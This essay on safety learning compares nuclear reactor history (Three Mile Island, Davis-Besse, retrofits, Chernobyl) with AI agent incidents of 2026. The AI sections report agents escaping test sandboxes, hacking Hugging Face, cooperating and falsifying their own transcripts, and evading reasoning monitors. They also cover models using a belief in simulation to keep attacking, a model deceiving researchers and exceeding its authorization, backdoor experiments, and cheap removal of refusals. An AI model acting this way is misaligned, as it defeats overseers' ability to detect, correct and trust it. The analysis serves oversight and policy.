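In a pressurized-water reactor, a tank called the pressurizer controls the system's pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by Jimmy Carter, found that on 28 March 1979 the plant's relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours.

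The control room's light for the valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The utility had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but it applied that lesson from operating experience badly.

No gauge measured the water level in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which normally rises and falls with the amount of water in the system. With the valve open, the pressure dropped until water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the core was running dry. Their training had conditioned them to keep the pressurizer from filling, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped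 damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the flow alone.

Other signs of the leak were hard to use. The pipe leading away from the valve was hot, but it had been hot for weeks, and the staff had not closed the backup valve, although their procedures required it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Several instrument readings were off the scale, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

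### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency water, apparently because they trusted the level reading. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant suffered no serious harm.

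The NRC later recognized that nobody had put together the information from such events. Worse, the President's Commission found that several people had understood the danger. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event could have uncovered the core, and that fuel damage was "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority worked out the problem and sent an analysis to Babcock and Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also had the analysis. None of these organizations warned the utilities.

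Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock and Wilcox engineer asked the company to give operators more precise instructions. The President's Commission on the accident found that this warning "fell between the cracks" and that acting on it could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock and Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its customers.

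Even a warning that reached Three Mile Island might have gone unread. Analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and their summaries could take months to reach the right person, who might then set them aside for several more months. Operators had one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The valve was also not officially classified as "safety-related", so the NRC's quality assurance requirements did not apply to it.

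### Learning from near misses

The AEC and the early NRC had concentrated on design and construction and had no comprehensive framework for regulating plant operations, according to *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of safety improvements. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stationed inspectors permanently at every commercial plant and set up an office to analyse operating data. The industry's new inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, began sharing operating experience among utilities. In 1983 the NRC rewrote its rules on which events utilities had to report. Today a plant must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and send a written report within 60 days.

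The NRC also began to analyse precursors, minor events that would have become serious accidents if one or two more things had failed. For each event $i$, analysts estimate $c_i$, the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. If the plants have run for $T$ reactor-years in total, a rough estimate of how often cores will be damaged is

$$F \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i$$

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse could have been used to estimate the risk of an accident. By early 1979, plants with Babcock and Wilcox reactors had run for about 30 reactor-years. If a repeat of the event at full power had a one in ten chance of damaging a core, which is much more optimistic than the company's own engineer was, core damage would occur about once in 300 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate was once in 20,000. With nine such plants running, an accident would be expected about every 33 years instead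 of every 2,200. One event is weak evidence, but the estimate would have justified a letter to the utilities.

In 1982 the first precursor study picked out 169 events from about 19,400 reports that utilities had filed between 1969 and 1979. The NRC now counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. Studying precursors lets engineers learn from events that could have led to core damage, which partly makes up for the shortage of experience that made the early operating record uninformative. But someone has to notice the event. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that a small leak, uncorrected for years, had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

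### Incidents with AI agents in 2026

The best-documented AI failures of 2026 involve agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Many happened while developers were testing how well a model could attack computer systems. Developers switch off some safeguards in these tests to find out what the model can do, and rely on keeping it off the internet.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
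|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model breaks into third-party systems during a test | January | August | September |
| Three more such cases at Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| An incident at Google | May | Not public | September, when Google confirmed it |
| Agents try to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | No confirmed developer | 28 September |
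| OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | Not public | 9 October |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September |

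*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the dates of the Canadian and Philadelphia cases. Neither case seems to have done much damage. The police website marked the tip as spam, and the Canadian government found no sign that the attempts had succeeded. Transluce, the research group that discovered those attempts, could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

The longest delays in the AI cases were in noticing the failures, rather than in telling others about them as at Davis-Besse. Anthropic took at least three months to discover the three cases that began in April, then announced them six days later. Three months is much shorter than the eighteen between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but an AI company may release one or two new models in that time. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July, the day it released Claude Opus 5.

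### The warning signs before Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what had happened from inside OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been set impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the software that scored them.

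OpenAI seemed at first to have missed this for about a week, the delay that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported in July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August described earlier signs. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried and failed to get onto the internet. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of their messages and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June an alert led on-call staff to the hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it.

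On 5 July, after the agents had crashed a shared software service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down and closed the gaps they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, when incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating. The break-in began four days later, through a different gap.

The discovery came 73 days after the first sign. As at Babcock and Wilcox, individuals inside the company had seen parts of the problem, but the people with the authority to stop it had not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as having missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Outsiders had some warning too, because in May METR had published an account of 44 incidents in which agents acted against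 their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments. Four companies, including OpenAI, had supplied information for it.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day, and had found its first three cases by the next. A misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might well have gone on running the same tests.

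OpenAI had little choice about this announcement, however, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in and contacted the FBI. Developers have been slower to publicise incidents that no victim had noticed. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* stresses that no court has tested the claims and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's competitors could not learn from about two-thirds of the incidents it had recognised.

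The same complaint contains evidence that OpenAI has become quicker at detecting failures. When an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, the company allegedly detected the escape within minutes. But no automatic system stopped the training run, which continued for two more hours until staff intervened.

### Complete records and their readers

Investigators knew as much as they did about Three Mile Island partly by luck. Babcock and Wilcox had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, and the NRC did not require one. AI developers can save every word a model writes and every command it issues. This is a large advantage, but they can learn from these records only if someone reads them. No one found the transcript of Anthropic's January incident for seven months, and the company's July search, which relied on an AI system, missed it.

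Such incidents are hard to find by sampling. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which the model attacked real systems. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a simple filter selected 9.2 million for closer review. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 770 years of full-time work to read those, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Anthropic reports that this wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

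AI readers can be misled by the records they are checking. This problem did not arise with the printer at Three Mile Island, which jammed but did not print false readings. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the worst case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was a simulation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face studied how to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

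Having many small failures is a mixed blessing for similar reasons. Precursor analysis relies on them, and AI companies have more of them than any reactor operator ever had. In September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Investigators need to know which incidents matter, just as the operators needed to know which of their 100 alarms mattered. Reactor analysts can rank events because they know which barriers remained and roughly how often each one fails.

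Nobody has such failure rates for the barriers around an AI agent, and agents working together make them harder to estimate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. An analyst who studied a single agent would call the barrier 99.9 per cent reliable, but the chance that at least one of the 1,200 succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1200}$, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can share what they find, one success lets them all through.

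### Running an incident again

A developer can restart a model from any point in a saved transcript, change what it sees, and see whether it acts differently. Reactor engineers could not replay an accident this way, so they had to build a substitute, such as the LOFT experiment with a valve stuck open.

Anthropic revised part of its first account after replaying the incidents. In July the company reported that Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, believed it was in a simulation. The company was also reassured by another case, in which its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised that its target was real. When researchers later reran that model from the same points, it kept attacking in most of the runs, and Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers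 made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have relied on the model's own statements about what it believed.

The company could not find a single root cause in the model's training. METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them thoroughly, with access to the models, complete transcripts, staff and training data. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and more than a thousand transcripts, and they call the access a good precedent. But OpenAI set the dates they could study and could redact what they published. Their remit excluded the May training runs and the company's own investigation, so they could not examine why staff had missed the early signs. The President's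 Commission, by contrast, obtained internal memos from the manufacturer and the regulator that revealed the most important failure. OpenAI has since begun a pilot that gives four outside groups access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of these groups, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.

### Models that recognise a test

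A valve works the same whether or not an inspector is watching, though a plant's staff may behave better, which is one reason for having inspectors there every day. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment in training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user or quietly sabotaging a task. After the training, the rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

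In Anthropic's incidents the models made the opposite error. They were on the real internet, but their written reasoning treated it as a simulation, and they did things they might otherwise have refused to do. When researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A model can therefore use the belief that nothing is real as an excuse. Telling a model the truth does not always help. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. In October the Associated Press reported Anthropic's finding that the model was very hard to divert from this attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people.

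A test may therefore make a model look better or worse than it will be in use. Because the developer cannot tell which, it cannot allow for the error with pessimistic assumptions, as reactor engineers did. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems.

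### Duties to report

Until recently, an AI company that discovered such an incident could mostly decide whom to tell. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

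California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours.

The definitions of reportable incidents matter as much as the reporting deadlines. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face break-in involved none of these. One other category might fit, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether falsified transcripts in a hacking test meet that description. California's suit against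 OpenAI instead relies on the law of public nuisance and unfair competition. The relief valve at Three Mile Island escaped attention in a similar way, because it did not count as "safety-related" until after its failure had wrecked a reactor.

Confidentiality may limit how much companies learn from one another's reports. The NRC publishes the event reports it receives, so any utility can read about a fault at another plant. California keeps the reports it receives confidential and will publish only an anonymous summary each year, starting in 2027. That may encourage companies to be frank, but it could also repeat what happened in 1978, when the regulator had an analysis of Davis-Besse that the utilities lacked. For now, developers learn more from one another's voluntary posts than they are likely to learn from the summary.

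The European, Californian and New York reporting deadlines all start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, and none of the three laws sets a time by which developers must search their own records. In California, a company that discovered a January incident in August would still have the full 15 days to report it.

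## Which mistakes can be undone: retrofits, withdrawals and accidents

Reporting a fault promptly helps only if somebody can still correct it. Correcting it may mean changing the design, taking the machine out of use or repairing the harm it has caused. A technology may allow one of these without the others.

### Running a reactor below full power

Once a utility had built a reactor, the quickest way to make it safer was to run it at lower power. Under the AEC's interim rules of June 1971, a utility whose plant exceeded the new limit on cladding temperature could comply by improving the cooling or reducing power. At lower power, the fuel holds less heat when a coolant pipe breaks and gives off less decay heat afterwards. Running at lower power is expensive, because a 1,000 MWe plant held to 90 per cent of its power loses 2,400 megawatt-hours of sales a day while its owner goes on repaying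 the same construction loans.

The rules covered old plants as well as new ones. For example, the AEC asked the Pacific Gas and Electric Company for an analysis of the cooling system already installed at Humboldt Bay, a small plant in northern California.

Critics led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked a federal court, and then the AEC, to shut down twenty plants or cut their power, because nobody had established that the emergency cooling would work. The court refused, partly because it thought the economic cost would be "substantial". The AEC also refused, noting that none of the experts the critics relied on supported so drastic a step. The D.C. Circuit upheld the AEC's decision in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The judges reasoned that if the AEC had to close plants whenever a witness at a safety hearing criticised them, it could never consider stricter standards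 without endangering the plants it had already licensed. They had a point, since officials will stop raising safety questions if doing so can force plants to close. But the ruling also made it much harder for critics to stop a running plant than to oppose a planned one.

Regulators did close plants when the fault was clear enough. In March 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because a computer program had underestimated the stress an earthquake would put on their pipes.

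The limits of 1971 turned out to be stricter than necessary. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed that its required methods were highly conservative and that the cladding would stay much cooler in a real accident than they predicted. It began to accept more realistic calculations, and its *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let utilities give up part of the margin and raise their power slightly. Some utilities had lost output for years to guard against a danger that was smaller than it looked. Officials could undo that mistake by changing a number, but they could not fix an undersized containment that way.

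### Rebuilding plants already in service

The fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975 burned for more than seven hours. It damaged cables for both the main safety equipment and its backups because the plant's layout put them close together. The Tennessee Valley Authority needed about eighteen months to bring the two reactors that had been running back into service.

In 1980 the NRC issued a fire rule that applied to existing plants. Each had to protect at least one complete set of the equipment needed to shut the reactor down, for instance with a wall that could resist fire for three hours, or with 20 feet of clear space plus detectors and sprinklers. Many utilities could not move their cables, so they wrapped them in fire-resistant material. In 1992 the NRC warned that the most popular wrapping had failed its fire tests. Dozens of plants had installed it, so seventeen years after the Browns Ferry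 fire their owners had to redo part of the repair.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required instruments that showed whether a relief valve had actually closed and whether the core had enough water. It also required the owners of small containments to fill them with nitrogen, in which hydrogen cannot burn. The instruments were easier to add because workers could fit them during an ordinary refuelling shutdown. EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of the utilities' research institute, claimed in June 1980 that the industry had already improved safety.

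Small plants could not always justify the cost of retrofits. The owner of Dresden 1 estimated that meeting the new rules would cost more than $300 million, and retired the plant in 1984. That was about $1,700 a kilowatt for the 180 MWe plant, compared with about $280 if the same sum were spent on a 1,065 MWe reactor at Browns Ferry. Pacific Gas and Electric gave up Humboldt Bay for similar reasons in 1983, and the first Indian Point reactor had closed permanently in 1974 because its emergency cooling did not meet the AEC's requirements. Utilities thus retired several of the small plants that had given the industry its early experience, but kept the large ones that had caused most of the worry, because those could spread the cost of retrofits over far more electricity.

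The containment was the hardest part to change. Touran (2025), in *Rickover's Memo as a Dunning-Kruger Curve*, mentions one attempt, at San Onofre in California, where the owner built a second containment around the first. Nobody did this for the small containments that relied on pools of water, a type Stephen Hanauer had wanted to discourage in 1972. Twenty-three American reactors had the earliest version, including Dresden 2 and 3 and all three at Browns Ferry. In 1989 the NRC asked their owners to add a strong vent pipe so that operators could release steam before the pressure broke the containment.

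Three reactors with the same kind of containment melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, after a tsunami cut off their power. Operators struggled to open the vents without electricity, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped. The NRC then ordered American owners to fit vents that would work in such conditions. Its staff also recommended filters to catch radioactive material, at roughly $15 million a reactor, but in 2013, 41 years after Hanauer's memo questioned this type of containment, the commissioners decided not to require them.

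### Withdrawing a model

AI developers can undo a release much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished in about a day. The company said it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened a check on flattery. Its tests before release had not measured flattery. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because test scores and early users' reactions were good.

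OpenAI corrected its model in four days by rolling it back, faster than any reactor owner could have corrected a design. But the rollback did not help people who had already acted on the model's advice, and it depended on OpenAI having a satisfactory earlier version to restore.

Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5, a model that people relied on, soon after its release. The company released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 would point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model, in an order that Anthropic said arrived at 5:21 p.m. (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it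 cut off everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

Anthropic argues that the suspension prevented very little. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but rivals could have checked it on their own models. If the finding is right, the government removed a product from the market while other models could still write the exploit.

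Businesses that had built the model into their work lost it without notice. InfoCom's Greek report *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who called such models "conditional infrastructure". He pointed out that renting computing from several cloud companies does not help a firm if a government stops the one company that makes the model. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

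Individuals become attached to models too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. A court saw a "substantial" cost in closing twenty reactors, and withdrawing a widely used AI model also has a cost. A developer can still switch off a model that hospitals and banks use, but it has more reason to hesitate with each new customer.

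A model is easiest to withdraw before anyone uses it. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times for a similar account. In a milder statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it described its work to the user.

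OpenAI gave up about seven weeks of sales, far less than a utility loses by abandoning a finished plant. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not entirely solve the problem. According to OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests of its conduct but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A developer can easily cancel one release, but competition limits how long it can delay the next one.

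### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these withdrawals worked because the model ran on computers that the developer controlled. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a private copy that the company cannot withdraw. Restricting who may download the weights gives little protection. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown demands, but copies had already spread. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model could also post them publicly, or keep the theft secret.

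Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 on extra training that stopped a version of Meta's Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests and left its general abilities almost intact. The nearest reactor equivalent would be a customer dismantling the emergency cooling after delivery, but an inspector would see that, whereas nobody inspects a model running on a private computer.

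There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, and a firm that holds its own copy is safe from the interruption that Fable 5's customers suffered, precisely because nobody can switch the copy off. A particular copy may also become less dangerous as stronger models help defenders repair software. That is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a software update cannot protect people from them.

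Keeping weights secret only delays the spread of an ability, because rivals reach it on their own or train their models on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average in general ability, though the gap for a specific dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. If a developer took about seven months to recognise a dangerous ability, as long as Anthropic took to find its January incident, an equivalent model might well be free to download before the developer withdrew its own. Reactor owners never faced this difficulty, because when the NRC shut down a plant in Pennsylvania, other people could not reproduce it within months.

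### How deep the repairs go

The shallowest way to repair a model is to add a filter, usually a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 this way, training the filter in under three weeks. The company reports that the filter stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and that government testers rated its safeguards as extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic aimed the filter at one technique, and it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company thinks nobody can make a model completely resistant to such techniques.

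Adding a filter doesn't change the model, just as adding a sprinkler doesn't move the cables. Fable 5 still has the abilities of Mythos 5, and the filter works only while Anthropic controls the computers, because an attacker who stole the weights could run the model without it.

Further training changes a model's weights, but often not very thoroughly. In 2023 researchers got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers tested the reverse, whether further training could remove bad behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. They then applied the standard methods for making models safe, and the bad behaviour largely survived in the biggest models. When they trained a model against examples that provoked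 the behaviour, it became better at recognising the trigger and hid the behaviour at other times. Because the researchers had planted the fault themselves, the experiment does not show how often such faults arise naturally. It does suggest that a developer could remove the visible signs of a fault and believe the fault was gone.

The most thorough repair is to train a new model from scratch on different data. In 2025 a group that included the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training. However, the models could still use dangerous information they were given. They were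 also tiny by current standards, and to apply the method to an existing large model, a developer would have to repeat its most expensive training run.

### Added devices or safer designs

These results give some support to *From Model Training to Model Raising*, which compares safeguards added after training to lipstick on a pig. It proposes using existing models to rewrite the training data, so that a new model would read a novel, for example, as the experience of a consistent first-person narrator with good values. The paper presents this as a research direction, reports no experiments on it, and acknowledges that it might be only one more layer of protection.

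American light water reactors weaken the paper's argument that Chernobyl discredited added safety devices, because their owners made them safer mainly by adding pumps, fire barriers, valve indicators, nitrogen and vents. They also retrained the operators. Touran likewise describes these reactors as commercially successful but heavily modified after unexpected events, including the 1983 failure of an automatic shutdown system at Salem in New Jersey and the accident at Fukushima. Most of the supposedly better designs that engineers tried never got beyond a few plants.

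The operating record is consistent with these additions having worked, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. American commercial reactors had one core melt in their first 500 or so reactor-years, up to March 1979, and none in about 4,700 since. If the risk had never changed, the chance that the only accident would fall in that early period would be about one in ten, so a sceptic could reasonably attribute the difference to luck.

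Safety additions can also do harm. At Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, the designers added metal plates late in the project to spread out the fuel if it melted in an accident. In October 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

In a light water reactor, the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens by itself when the water boils away. The Chernobyl reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its chain reaction could speed up as water turned to steam. Soviet engineers later corrected this partly by changing the fuel, which is closer to retraining a model than to filtering it. The paper is therefore right that a sound design matters more than devices for controlling the chain reaction. But no fuel can produce power without also producing decay heat, so every reactor needs some way to remove it.

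Even the safest recent designs deal with decay heat by adding something. Westinghouse's AP1000, a light water reactor, keeps a large tank of water above the containment, and gravity can deliver that water for three days without electricity. This is better than a pump, which can fail. Georgia Power brought the first two American AP1000s into service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion. The country's other ninety-odd reactors continued to rely on older designs and their retrofits.

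Some dangers in AI resemble the chain reaction at Chernobyl, in that a developer can design them out. A model may not need detailed knowledge of pathogens to be useful to most customers, as the filtering experiment suggests. Skill at breaking into computers looks more like decay heat. A model that can find software faults to repair them can also find faults to exploit, so the developer probably cannot train the danger away and will need to keep safeguards in place for as long as the model runs.

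### Accidents that leave someone to learn from them

People can retrofit or withdraw a technology only if they survive its first failure and are still able to act. The containment kept that possible at Three Mile Island. The reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and fewer than 20 escaped. About 144,000 people temporarily left the area. The clean-up took some fourteen years and nearly $1 billion, and the reactor never ran again, but almost all the damage stayed inside the building. The NRC and the utilities then had time to study the wrecked core and change the other plants.

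Chernobyl had no containment to hold its release, which spread across Europe. Walker and Wellock note that iodine-131 levels around Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania were three times as high after Chernobyl as they had been after the plant's own accident. Some of the contamination has since decayed. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days and was almost gone within three months. Caesium-137 takes thirty years to lose half, so about 40 per cent of what fell in 1986 is still there. Even so, other countries learned from the accident, and engineers altered the remaining reactors of the same type, some of which are still running in Russia.

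Trial and error fails altogether when one error can end the trials. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, made this point in 2002 about all dangers of that kind. Let $r_i$ be the chance that the $i$th model a company releases causes a disaster from which nobody recovers. The chance of getting through $n$ releases is

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

Suppose that the first release carries a 1 in 100 risk, and that the developer learns enough from each model to halve the risk of the next. The chance of surviving any number of releases is then about 98 per cent. Now suppose that the first release carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000, but that the risk doubles each time because abilities grow faster than safeguards. After ten releases the chance of survival is about 90 per cent and falling quickly. These numbers are invented, but they show that the trend matters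 more than the starting point. A good record is also poor reassurance, because the first ten releases would probably look equally safe in both cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the risk to rise in this way. They think a system much more capable than people could stop them from switching it off or correcting it, which would make a later retrofit impossible. The leaders of AI companies do not dismiss this risk. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

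OpenAI nevertheless defends iterative deployment. It wrote in 2025 that it had once pictured human-level AI arriving in a single moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, went further that year in an essay that treats AI as a "normal technology". They argue that organisations are slow to hand over important work to new machines, which leaves time to find and fix failures on a small scale. They would put more effort into making society resilient than into preventing a single catastrophic accident.

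Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, holds a position between these camps. He objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Even if people cannot recover from the worst failure, they may still be able to learn from the smaller failures that come before it. This is a strong objection, and the harmless event at Davis-Besse in 1977 supports it.

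The objection does require small failures to be visible and to resemble the large one. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, people stopped them, and the company later resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg reports. Christiano would hope for this pattern. But cutting off internet access is a barrier, like a containment building, and agents had already got through earlier versions of it. If new models also become better at recognising tests and evading monitors, as OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests, developers may see fewer of the small failures they need to learn from just as the large ones become more dangerous.

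## Industry bodies and regulators as a model for AI

An industry learns more from small failures when its companies tell each other about them, which American utilities rarely did before the Three Mile Island accident. In December 1979, two months after the President's Commission urged them to enforce their own standards, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every utility that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Some people now want AI companies to create a similar body, although AI companies compete much harder than utilities did.

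### How INPO works

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then had about 400 staff and a yearly budget of $99 million, which utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

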